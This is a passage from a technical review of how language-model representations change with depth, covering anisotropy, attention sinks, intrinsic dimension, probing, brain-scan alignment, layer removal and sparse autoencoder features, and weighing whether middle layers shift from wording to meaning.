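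The conflict with spectral entropy is harder to explain this way, because entropy and the variance share are both computed from the same list of variances. If one direction holds 90% of the variance in 4,096 coordinates, the exponential of the entropy is at most about 3.2, reached when the remaining 10% is spread evenly over all the other directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who cite the bell-shaped curves, put the middle-layer share above 90%. Last-token states with a strong rise in entropy are unlikely to be that concentrated. More plausibly, the two groups measured different sets of vectors, since Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled tokens from many positions and Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token.

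Schulte and Rügamer use the same distinction to explain another mismatch. Viswanathan and colleagues found that cosine similarity rises with depth in Llama, but they compared tokens from the same prompt. These tokens share context, so we should expect them to become more alike.

### Attention sinks and very long first tokens

Pooling all positions includes the first token of each text, which behaves unlike the others. Each attention layer has several parallel units called heads, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token, often a marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to one, so placing most of the weight on the sink allows the head to contribute almost nothing.

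Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect attention sinks to the compression valley, the low entropy that Skean and colleagues had found in middle layers. They measured six models, including Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Pythia, on about 7,500 mathematics problems. When the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, entropy dropped and attention to that token rose sharply. The layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

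They also proved that a long first vector must lower entropy. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors in the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the others and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. The strongest direction must capture at least as much as the direction of the first vector does. Along that direction, the first token contributes $M$ and the others $\alpha R$, so

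$$\text{share}_1 \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

This share uses the vectors without subtracting their average. In a 1,000-token prompt where the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 999. One direction then holds at least about 91% of the total, even if every other vector is perpendicular to it. If the first vector has length 1,000, the minimum is 99.9%. In Pythia-410M's middle layers, the measured values nearly equal the bound calculated from $M$ and $R$, so the first token accounts for almost all of the effect.

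The same reasoning can produce a bell-shaped curve in pooled data, even after subtracting the average. Suppose every text has 128 tokens, the first token has the same vector in all texts, and the other vectors spread evenly around zero in many directions:

| Length of the first token's vector relative to the others | Share of variance on the first direction |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 44% |
| 100 times | 98.7% |
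| 1,000 times | 99.99% |

The assumption of a shared vector is realistic. *All Bark and No Bite* found that the average cosine between first tokens was above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the length ratio falls from over 1,000 to below 10 near the output, mostly because the ordinary vectors grow. This would bring the variance share back down.

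Lengthening the first-token vectors would hardly change a neighbour-based estimate of dimension. Only one vector in 128 is a first token, and lengthening it leaves the distances between the other 127 unchanged. The pooled vectors could therefore have nearly all their variance along one direction while the TwoNN estimate stayed nearly the same.

### What happens without the long first token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing the MLP's addition to the first token at the layers where that token's vector becomes very long, while leaving its attention update in place. In Llama-3-8B, doing this at the first layer kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it normally falls to 0.02. The share of heads using the first token as a sink fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1, and that token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others. Some of their plots show normalised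 entropy, so these values are safer to compare with each other than with results from other papers.

Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up the long vector in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, sinks remained after the compression was gone. In Gemma-7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the model produces the same imbalance by shortening the others.

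These interventions are strong evidence about what causes low entropy within a prompt, but not all anisotropy comes from first tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that leaving out the first token removes most of the strongest direction's dominance in GPT-2 but little of it in the Pythia models. Other sinks might account for some of the remaining dominance. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks at other positions in certain models, with properties unlike those of the first-token sink. Full stops might also contribute, since *All Bark and No Bite* found unusual values on them too. Some last-token samples may include full stops, because a text cut at an arbitrary point can end in one.

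Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a broader theory in which a model mixes information between tokens over roughly the first 20% of its depth, compresses it until about 85%, and then refines its output. Compression does not always start where the dimension peak does. The peak also starts at about 20% of the depth in most of Cheng and colleagues' models, but in Llama-3-8B the first token's vector is already very long after the first layer, while the peak starts only around layer 6 or 7. The long vector also appears at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M, whatever the prompt, so where it appears does not depend on how hard the text is to interpret.

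They also link compression to embedding quality, which was best at relative depths of 25% to 75% on 32 tasks. They explain the link by saying that compression discards redundant information and keeps high-level content. But deleting the first token from the calculation would remove most of the measured compression without changing any other token's vector, so low entropy of this kind cannot by itself make those vectors better summaries. The sink might still help indirectly by limiting how much later tokens mix. Testing embeddings from the altered models would show whether it does.

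*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* reports a similar sequence in Evo, a model of DNA, so the mechanism evidently does not require language. Isotropy peaks at layers 9 and 10. At layer 11, the longest token vectors grow sharply, the pattern tied to the first token strengthens, and isotropy collapses.

### Isotropy at the last token

Measuring last tokens avoids the problem with first tokens, and the result in the middle layers is the opposite of the bell-shaped anisotropy curve. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) applied IsoScore to the last tokens of multiple-choice questions in five models. Isotropy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or somewhat later, and then dropped sharply within one layer.

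At the drop, the questions separated into clusters by answer letter. The table gives the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the layers before and after the drop, for easy science questions with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Layers before and after the drop | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 and 15 | 29% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 and 17 | 47% | 89% |
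| Mistral-7B | 18 and 19 | 58% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 and 24 | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 and 27 | 26% | 68% |

Isotropy has to fall when clusters like these form. Four cluster centres span at most three directions, so as the questions gather around four answers, more of the variance lies along those three directions. The distances within a cluster need not change in the same way, which may be why Coskun and colleagues found no significant change in the TwoNN estimate. Doimo and colleagues found a sharp fall in dimension on such questions, but they used GRIDE, and the fall occurred over three layers.

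Across datasets, prompt formats and numbers of examples, accuracy was higher when isotropy dropped more steeply (rank correlation −0.84). The change in dimension was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.03). Similarity between neighbouring layers, measured by CKA, also fell where isotropy dropped. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because Coskun and colleagues chose each pair of layers at a point where isotropy, clustering and CKA changed together.

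They also artificially raised isotropy in the layer after the drop, which broke up the clusters and significantly reduced accuracy. This shows that the concentrated directions matter for the answer, but not that isotropy itself does, since evening out the variance also weakens the few directions that separate the answers.

The sudden drop in isotropy therefore marks the turn towards output. In Llama-3.1-8B it comes almost exactly at the late border that Sakajo and colleagues found between groups of similar layers. The gradual rise before it is more relevant to an abstraction phase, and it agrees with Schulte and Rügamer's entropy curves on ordinary text. The differences between these studies become easier to follow when the vectors and the formula stand side by side:

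| Study | Vectors | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh | Words from many sentences | Mean cosine | Generally rises, steeply near the end in GPT-2 |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Pooled tokens | Share of variance on the first direction | Highest in the middle of decoders |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Spectral entropy, average not subtracted | Low through the middle |
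| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens | Mean cosine | Nearly flat before the last layer |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens | Spectral entropy, average subtracted | Rises, then falls |
| Coskun and colleagues | Last tokens of exam questions | IsoScore | Rises, then drops sharply |

### Anisotropy as a product of training

Attention sinks explain where some of the concentrated variance is. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose an account of why training produces strong directions at all, starting from the fact that some words are far more common than others. They followed the input vector of each vocabulary token through copies of a model saved during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance.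 In the encoder EuroBERT, the correlation was weaker, at −0.2 in one size and 0.1 in another.

Their theory treats the vectors around a word as samples from a curved surface. Let $r$ be the distance between two points along the surface, $t$ the straight-line distance, and $\kappa$ a measure of how strongly the surface bends. For nearby points,

$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \frac{\kappa r^4}{12}$$

Curvature therefore changes the squared distance by a fraction $\kappa r^2/12$, so the effect is one hundredth as large for points ten times closer together. If the vectors of frequent words cluster tightly, the sampled patch looks almost flat. Bernas and colleagues argue that, in that case, training strengthens the directions along the patch more than those perpendicular to it.

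They tested this by estimating a few such directions from a model's activations during training and comparing them with the gradients, the adjustments that training computes for the model. The estimated directions captured an unusually large part of the gradients' size. They also captured much more of the gradients' anisotropy than the same number of perpendicular directions did. This held for both encoders and decoders.

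This is good evidence that ordinary training favours a limited set of directions. On this account, anisotropy can develop from word frequencies and the way gradients accumulate, without a separate stage of abstraction. This fits the growth of anisotropy that Razzhigaev and colleagues saw during training, and might also help explain why a strong direction remains in Pythia without the first token, though that needs its own test. But the theory does not predict which layers should be most anisotropic, so it cannot replace the sink explanation for the bell-shaped curve.

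### What follows for an abstraction phase

The bell-shaped curve is not good evidence against an abstraction phase. Much of it probably comes from first tokens, which the last-token dimension profiles leave out, and representations can have both high variance along one direction and a high neighbour-based dimension anyway. For the same reason, the compression valley is not good evidence that the middle layers distil meaning. The nearly flat cosine curves are not evidence for or against either claim.

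Last-token entropy and IsoScore agree with the dimension profile, since both rise towards the middle of the network. This modestly supports the view that the representations of different texts spread out there. But if the dimension estimates largely reflect this linear spread, as Schulte and Rügamer suspect, the agreement is not independent confirmation. The agreement also doesn't show what the added variation represents. Researchers have tied only the late sharp change in isotropy to known content, namely the letter of an answer.

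## Whether the change in geometry is a change from wording to meaning

To connect the rise in dimension to meaning, researchers have used probes, brain recordings, sentences that differ only in structure, and experiments that remove layers.

### What a probe's accuracy can show

A probe can label sentences correctly from a layer's hidden states only if those states differ in a way that matches the labels, but the model may not use that difference. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information that enters at layer 12 remains unless a later layer cancels it. If a probe for word order scores 85% at both layer 12 and layer 30, the layers in between may have used the information or only passed it along. Cheng and colleagues' probes stayed accurate on abstract tasks after the peak in intrinsic dimension, but this is weak evidence that later layers use abstract information.

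To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the model's predictions change. Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), whom Baroni and colleagues cite, conclude that probing for syntax does not explain how models perform on targeted tests of grammar.

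A probe can also compute a property that the model has not computed. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is $a = +1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and another coordinate, $b$, encodes the verb's number in the same way. The sentence is grammatical when $ab = 1$. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, because it only uses a weighted sum of the coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to compare $a$ with $b$ and classify all four correctly, even if the model has never compared the subject with the verb.

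The probes Cheng and colleagues used had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the probes could have done this. The control with randomly reassigned labels does not rule it out, because comparing two coordinates is a simple rule that a probe can learn without memorising.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* largely removes this worry about timing. It used linear probes trained on 100,000 sentences per task, and accuracy on the abstract tasks was still highest near the dimension peak. The paper labels all of these tasks "semantic", but one tests only whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The result is therefore evidence that syntax and meaning, taken together, become easier to extract, but it does not separate the two.

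### Brain recordings from people listening to stories

Brain recordings can test this without relying on labels chosen by a researcher. Cheng and Antonello used scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For each word, they gave a language model the word and at least 256 tokens of context, and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then fitted a linear model to predict activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from the hidden states from two to eight seconds earlier, because blood flow responds slowly.

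This gave each layer a score for how well it predicted the brain, which they compared with the layer's estimated dimension. The correlation between the two, averaged over voxels, was 0.91 for OPT-125M, 0.96 for OPT-1.3B, 0.85 for OPT-13B and 0.90 for Pythia-6.9B. The participation ratio correlated with brain prediction about as strongly in the OPT models, at 0.94, 0.82 and 0.85. In Pythia, where the participation ratio generally rises through the layers instead of forming a hump, the correlation was −0.05. Brain prediction is therefore less reliably linked to linear spread than to neighbour-based dimension, though this difference comes from one model.

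The correlation of 0.96 is between two curves over 24 layers, both low at the ends and high in the middle. It does not measure how accurately the model predicts brain activity. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, which used the same three listeners, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity was only on the order of 0.1, even for the best layers.

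The positions of the peaks are more informative than the correlations. The follow-up added recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast, and found these layers:

| Model | Number of layers | Highest estimated dimension | Best at predicting scans | Best at predicting electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
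| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |

The best layers are close to the peak in intrinsic dimension, but not consistently before or after it, so these results cannot show whether meaning forms at the peak or accumulates after it.

The brain results help to separate two possible functions of the middle layers. A hidden state might predict the brain well because it is good at predicting the next word. In OPT-1.3B, however, the layer that best predicts the scans is layer 17, just where the model's next-word predictions start to improve sharply. Those predictions keep improving until the last layer, while brain prediction gets worse. The follow-up analysed dimension and next-word error together, across language and speech models. For the scans, a rise of one standard deviation in dimension went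 with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in brain prediction, and next-word error had almost no effect. For the electrodes, both had an effect, but that of dimension was about four times as large.

This is good evidence that the middle layers resemble the brain for some reason other than readiness to predict the next word, but weaker evidence that the reason is meaning. Wording and meaning change together in a story, so it is hard to tell whether a voxel responds to particular words or to what the sentence describes. Activity in the primary auditory cortex did not follow the dimension profile, so the relation is at least specific to higher-level regions. But the follow-up cites Kauf and colleagues (2024), who traced the resemblance between models and the brain mainly to the meanings of words rather than syntax. The middle layers could therefore predict brain activity well without having analysed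 whole sentences.

### Captions and pictures

Brain scans of people looking at pictures separate wording from meaning more clearly. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* used scans of eight people viewing 906 photographs. Each photograph had six captions, one from a person and five from AI models. The researchers ran the captions through language models trained only on text and used the hidden states to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The viewers never saw the captions, so the wording could not have affected their brain activity. A hidden state can therefore predict that activity only through what the caption says about the picture.

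The caption vectors predicted brain activity almost as well as features from image models did. The best results came from Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, two language models trained further to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. Qwen3 Embedding predicted best at layers 26 to 29 and KaLM Embedding at layers 31 to 35, in each case just after the last stretch of high estimated dimension. The viewers had also arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity, and the distances between caption vectors matched these arrangements best in the same layers that best predicted brain activity.

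These results favour the view that meaning is clearest just after the peak. But they come from models trained to bring similar meanings together, and a model trained only to predict the next token may not do this at the same depth. The dimension estimates also came from the captions themselves, and each caption has five others that describe the same photograph. An estimate with small neighbourhoods may therefore measure differences between descriptions of one photograph, while an estimate with large neighbourhoods may measure differences between photographs.

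Some kinds of content were clearest at deeper layers than others. In Qwen3 Embedding, the pattern of similarities between captions matched the face and body areas best at layer 24, but the place areas best at layer 31. In KaLM Embedding, the match with the place areas was best at layer 46, more than ten layers after the others. If different kinds of content dominate the distances at different depths, there may be no single layer at which "meaning" appears.

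The captions' success could also come from individual words. A caption that contains "face" is likely to describe a picture with a face in it, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that word meanings account for most of the captions' success. This would still go beyond wording in one sense, because the hidden state must relate "train" to "locomotive", but it would not require the model to identify who did what to whom.

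### Sentences that differ only in structure

Baroni and colleagues tested sentence structure directly by measuring how the dimension profile changes between sentences that contain almost the same words. They used the six models in which they had already located the peak with ordinary text.

Their main contrast used 50,000 pairs of four-clause sentences. In one version, "and" joins the clauses, as in "the tutor is writing and the banker is listening". In the other, "that" replaces every "and", which puts each clause inside the one before it. A second contrast moved a relative clause from the end of a sentence ("The politicians advised the potters that were waiting") to the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting"). The third compared ambiguous phrases with unambiguous ones. In "the friend of the mother who gave birth", either woman could have given birth, but if "boy"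 replaces "friend", only the mother could have.

| More complex structure | Where its estimated dimension is higher |
|---|---|
| Nested clauses with "that" | From within or just before the peak onwards, though considerably earlier in Qwen-2.5-14B |
| Relative clause in the middle | Mostly before the peak; afterwards the difference disappears or, in four models, reverses |
| Ambiguous relative clause | Across most of the network, by a small margin |

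The mix of final words can distort comparisons of dimension, but it does not explain the difference for nested clauses, because both versions of a pair end in the same verb. The verbs come from a list of 65, so in a sample of 10,000 sentences each verb ends about 154. The two nearest neighbours that TwoNN uses for a sentence can therefore both end in the same verb as that sentence. This means the estimates mostly compare how the same word's representation varies in nested and flat sentences.

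Predictability is a more serious alternative explanation. The complex version of every contrast was harder for all six models to predict, so its higher dimension might reflect uncertainty rather than structure. But in Llama-3-8B, nesting and moving the relative clause to the middle raised the average surprisal per token by similar amounts, 0.26 and 0.24. These increases would not by themselves explain why one difference in dimension appears around the peak and the other before it.

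The nesting result is the best evidence that the peak is related to sentence structure, but the difference was clear with four clauses, usually weaker with three, and absent or very small with two. A model must represent the difference between "and" and "that" even in a two-clause sentence, so the estimate seems to change only when there is a lot of structure.

The relative clauses fit the idea of a single switch less well. When the clause is in the middle, the model has to connect "were waiting" with "potters" across it. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the early difference reflects matching singular and plural forms, which they regard as a lower-level process tied to words. But connecting a subject with its verb is syntax, which Cheng and colleagues count as abstract information, so some abstract processing may begin before the peak.

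The later reversal probably depends on where the sentence ends. When the relative clause comes last, the final token is inside it, which could raise the estimated dimension as nested clauses do. Baroni and colleagues tested this with sentences that do not end inside a relative clause, such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", and found no high dimension after the peak. The test is imperfect because these sentences end in a noun and the others in a verb, and estimates can differ between classes of final word.

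They also compared the two versions of each pair using information imbalance. In five of the six models, starting around the peak, nested sentences predicted the neighbours of flat sentences better than flat sentences predicted those of nested ones. This makes sense if a nested sentence contains the information in the flat one and adds more, such as what a person is babbling about. For the relative clauses, whose two versions describe the same event, neither version was the better predictor.

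The overall similarity was very high for both contrasts, with an imbalance of at most about 0.1. Active and passive sentences had an imbalance close to zero. We can't tell how much of that similarity reflects meaning, because the two versions share nearly all their words, including the last one. A useful control would keep the words but swap the roles, so that Bill humiliates the waiter in one sentence and the waiter humiliates Bill in the other. If the middle layers represent meaning, these two sentences should match less well than an active sentence and its passive version.

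### The final word survives the peak

If the model moved from wording to meaning at the peak, we might expect the representations of texts with the same words but different content to move apart there. Osman and colleagues found that nearly all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun until the later layers, so the last word showed no such change at the peak.

The result is easiest to see in their set with 5,000 different final nouns. Only two of the 10,000 passages end in each noun, so by chance the closest passage to any given one would share its last word about once in 10,000 cases. In Qwen3-8B, the closest passage shared the last word nearly every time throughout the early and middle layers, even though the contexts were unrelated.

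This contradicts the claim that the model discards surface information at the peak, if surface information includes the identity of the last word. That word still largely determines which texts are neighbours in the layers where dimension is highest. It loses much of its influence only in the later layers, as the representations shift towards a different word, the one the model will output.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Cheng and colleagues' surface probes tested for the length of a sentence and for whether certain words appeared anywhere in it. Earlier words could become harder to extract from the last token's hidden state while the last token's own word stays prominent. The two studies also measured different things, because a probe can detect signals that barely affect the distances between texts.

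Passages that end in the same noun usually share that noun's meaning, so clustering by noun is partly clustering by meaning. But the 5,000 common nouns probably include many near-synonyms. If the middle layers arranged texts by meaning alone, a passage ending in "doctor" should sometimes be closer to one ending in "physician" than to an unrelated passage ending in "doctor". The high shares suggest that this seldom happens. A direct test would use pairs of synonyms and words such as "bank" that have two unrelated meanings. If the layers arrange texts by meaning, passages ending in synonyms should cluster together, and passages ending in "bank" should split into those about rivers and those about money.

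Acevedo and colleagues' comparison of English sentences with their Italian translations remains the better evidence that the middle layers represent meaning, since the two languages share few word forms. But part of the agreement between translations could come from words that correspond one to one.

Osman and colleagues found a dimension peak in passages that all end in the same noun, so the peak must come from the context. Together with the high share of neighbours that end in the same word, this suggests that the middle layers add information about context to the last word's representation while keeping information about the word itself. If so, "from wording to meaning" describes which information becomes easier to extract, and no information need be lost.

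### What removing layers shows

Removing a layer tests whether the model needs it. Baroni and colleagues follow a procedure from earlier work, including Lad and colleagues (2025), *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and Gromov and colleagues (2025), *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* cites Lad and colleagues for the view that models build features of the input up to the middle layers, then gradually turn them into a next-token prediction.

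Removing an early layer alters the input to more of the remaining layers than removing a late one, so we should expect it to do more harm even if all layers did equally important work. A dip in accuracy from removing layers in the middle of the network is more informative because it goes against this trend.

In four of their six models, Baroni and colleagues found a dip within the dimension peak for both nested and flat four-clause sentences. The extra sensitivity of nested sentences was typically clearest in the earlier layers. The peak therefore seems to matter for long sentences with several clauses, nested or not, and the extra difficulty of nesting is not confined to the peak.

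Counting unchanged next-token predictions is a crude measure, because a small change in probabilities can reverse the order of two likely tokens, and the original prediction was not necessarily better. Comparing the full probability distributions gives similar results, so the dips are not just a product of the cruder measure.

A missing dip doesn't prove that a layer does nothing, either, since removing several neighbouring layers together could change a lot even if removing one changes little. Sakajo and colleagues removed layers from a Llama model and showed that the deeper ones can matter a great deal for mathematics problems.

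Exchanging two neighbouring layers would test whether their order matters. If the model switched abruptly from wording to meaning, exchanging layers across the boundary should do more damage than exchanging layers on the same side of it. If the change were gradual, the damage should vary smoothly with depth. Comparing the results for ordinary and nested sentences with each model's dimension profile would help show whether the start of the peak is a boundary.

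### Changing dimension itself

None of these removals isolates dimension from the rest of what a layer does. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* comes closer with WavLM-base-plus, a 12-layer speech model. The researchers fine-tuned its first nine layers to predict the listeners' brain scans. Afterwards, layer 9 predicted the scans better, and its semantic content and estimated dimension both increased.

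They then trained the model to match the hidden states of Llama-3-8B for the same stories instead. Brain prediction and semantic content rose again, but estimated dimension did not. Semantic content, as they measured it, can therefore increase without a rise in estimated dimension.

The measure of semantic content is narrow. It tests how well a linear model can predict the GloVe vector of the word being spoken. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so a speech model could improve on this test just by recognising words better. The dimension estimates at layer 9 also used only each point's two nearest neighbours, where noise has the greatest effect, so some of the increase after training on brain scans could be noise.

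In both experiments, the researchers changed something else and measured the effect on dimension. They varied dimension directly only in random features, which turn each word into a set of numbers without any training on language. Raising their dimension improved predictions of brain activity a little, but the correlation between predicted and measured activity levelled off at about 0.04 once dimension passed 150. High dimension is therefore not enough to make a representation resemble the brain's.

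Coskun and colleagues' experiment with isotropy does not fill this gap, because they changed linear spread and not neighbour-based dimension.

A more direct experiment would take the hidden states at a peak layer, shrink the variation that the abstract probes do not rely on until the GRIDE estimate fell to its pre-peak level, and then run the remaining layers on the altered states. If the model's predictions hardly changed, high dimension would be a by-product of the processing. If they became much worse, the researchers would need a control that removed the same amount of variance without lowering the estimate, because any large change to the hidden states can disrupt later layers.

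## Whether the timing matches results from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to find the depth at which a language model's representations change. If the model shifts from representing wording to representing meaning at some layer, features tied to particular words should become rarer there, and features that respond to the same content in different wordings should replace them. Few SAE studies have measured exactly this. Some compare the directions of features in neighbouring layers, while others look at when features activate or which tokens they favour. The choice of measure can move the estimated location of the change from the early layers to the late ones.

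### A break in the first layers

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports the sharpest change. The researchers counted a feature as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with that of some feature in the next layer. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no match in layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer-1 features had none in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and they fell below 5% in later layers. A cosine of 0.3 is a lenient threshold, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the many unmatched features in layer 0 mean that most directions did change between the first two layers.

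The researchers also compared the 50 strongest directions of each dictionary with those of the next, using a score that is 1 for identical sets of directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This score showed a clean break only in GPT-2 small, where it was 0.26 at the first step and about 0.95 at each of the next four. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.23 at the first step, between 0.34 and 0.42 at the next four, and 0.51 on average after that.

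How we should interpret the break depends on which hidden states the dictionaries take as input. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) uses the same public dictionaries for GPT-2 small and describes the layer-8 dictionary as taking the hidden state just before that layer. If the others follow this pattern, the layer-0 dictionary takes the token's vector before any attention. The break then marks the first point at which context can affect the hidden state, so we should expect features to change there regardless of how the model processes meaning.

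The Gemma dictionaries are applied to the hidden state after each layer, so layer 0 already includes some context. The break at the next step is nearly as large, so the first arrival of context can't fully explain it. Accumulation might explain part of it. Suppose the token's vector has variance 1 and every layer adds an unrelated update with variance 5. The totals are 1, 6, 11 and 16, so the share of each layer's variance that was already present one layer earlier is 17%, then 55%, then 69%. The updates are all the same size, but the first step looks like a break because the initial variance is so small. A dictionary with a limited number of features would probably use most of them for the new variation.

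### The same dictionaries with a different matching rule

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used the same GPT-2 dictionaries but compared features by when they activate instead of by their directions. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some feature in the next layer. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. By this measure, features change most near the output, whereas the comparison of directions found the most change near the input.

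Both results can be correct. If a layer rotated every hidden state in the same way, each feature would point in a new direction and no longer match by cosine similarity, but it would still activate on the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues give a consistent example, in which a layer-0 feature for words about panic has a correlation of 0.97 with a layer-1 feature for intense fear or alarm, and the chain continues up to layer 5. A feature's activations can evidently stay similar across the step where most directions change. Rotations preserve distances, so feature directions can change this way without affecting the ID profile.

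The high turnover partly reflects a strict correlation threshold. If a feature activates equally strongly on 1,000 tokens out of millions, and its successor does so on 900 of them, their correlation is about 0.949. That is below the threshold, so the feature counts as having disappeared even though its successor is nearly the same. Balcells and colleagues found features that narrowed in this way. For example, a layer 2 feature that responds to evidence in courts, economics and science is followed in layer 4 by one that responds mainly to evidence in court. They also checked whether the missing features were in the part of the next layer that its dictionary fails to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that features split or merge, which seems more like step-by-step refinement than a switch from wording to meaning.

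### How many features stand for single tokens

The share of features tied to one word may be a more direct measure of surface information. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, with 331 in layer 0, 17 in layer 1 and no more than four in any later layer. A feature counted as single-token if it activated at least 30% less strongly on its second token than on its first and if one complete word filled at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations.

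Dooms and Wilhelm reached very different figures for the same dictionaries. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token presented by itself, whereas only one of the 24,576 features is a single-token feature under the stricter definition. Word identity therefore appears to be gone from the features after the first layer or two under the stricter definition, but still dominant two thirds of the way up under Dooms and Wilhelm's measure.

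The dictionary's training also affects the count. Short sequences recur far more often than long ones, so a dictionary can easily reduce its error by memorising them. Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table that supplies a fixed vector for each token and leaves the features to represent the rest. In these dictionaries, fewer than 5% of the features activated on any single token. A researcher using this design would therefore conclude that layer 8 was mostly about context, even though the language model was the same. Larger ordinary dictionaries, by contrast, had features that each responded to fewer tokens.

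Even so, Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation is based partly on the hidden states themselves. They compared the hidden state at a prompt's last token with the states that single tokens produce without context. At every layer of every model they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time. This fits Osman and colleagues' finding that passages with the same last word stay close together until the later layers. Neither result shows a depth at which the model discards information about the last word.

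The profile for Gemma-2-2B looks much flatter than GPT-2's, but much of that flatness comes from using a different detector. The Gemma detector picks features whose direction matches one token's vector much better than any other's, with the cutoff set at the 99th percentile of each layer separately. It can therefore select at most about 164 of the 16,384 features in each layer, and the counts run from 51 to 157. The peak also depends on who trained the SAEs, since the highest count is at layer 2 with Google's SAEs and at layer 6 with another family trained on the same model.

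### From features that read tokens to features that write them

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classify features without running any text through the model. An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it back to the hidden state. They compare the detecting direction with the model's table of input tokens and the adding direction with the matrix that produces next-token scores. A feature passes their test if its ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes is linked to "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They call such features semantic, but the test identifies coherent groups of tokens, not the meaning of a sentence.

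In Llama-3.1-8B, features that detect input tokens are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that promote output tokens are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of all features at the last layer. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where each type makes up less than 1% of features.

We would expect this if the middle layers dealt with something more abstract than words, but also if they kept word information in directions that we can't read with the input table or the output matrix. The crossing point is not very firm either. Liu and Deng set the cutoffs for the input curve from layer 3 and for the output curve from layer 20, using the median in each case. Moving the percentile between 25 and 75 kept the ranking of layers similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.785 for the input curve and 0.971 for the output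 curve, but the curves might not still cross at layer 11. Liu and Deng treat layer 11 as the border between an input phase and an output phase. Because they define both phases by links to tokens, the border does not by itself mark the start of abstraction.

The two curves don't cross in Gemma 2. The model uses the same embedding table for input and output, so both curves have the same U shape, high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the output. The features feed most directly into the next layer's attention in the middle layers, which is roughly the opposite pattern. Liu and Deng also counted the features with specialised roles in the next layer's attention. In Gemma 2 this count rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between short-range and full attention. The architecture can therefore create patterns across an SAE's layers that are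 unrelated to abstraction.

Deleting features gives some causal evidence about the turn towards output. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting a single-token feature lowers the model's score for that token. In one family of dictionaries, the average effect grows from 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.182 in the last quarter, and its rank correlation with depth is 0.97. Deleting features in early layers also disturbs the following layers much more than deleting them in late layers. This looks like a steady change of role, though the rank correlation could also be high if most of the growth happened over a few layers.

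### Features that ignore wording

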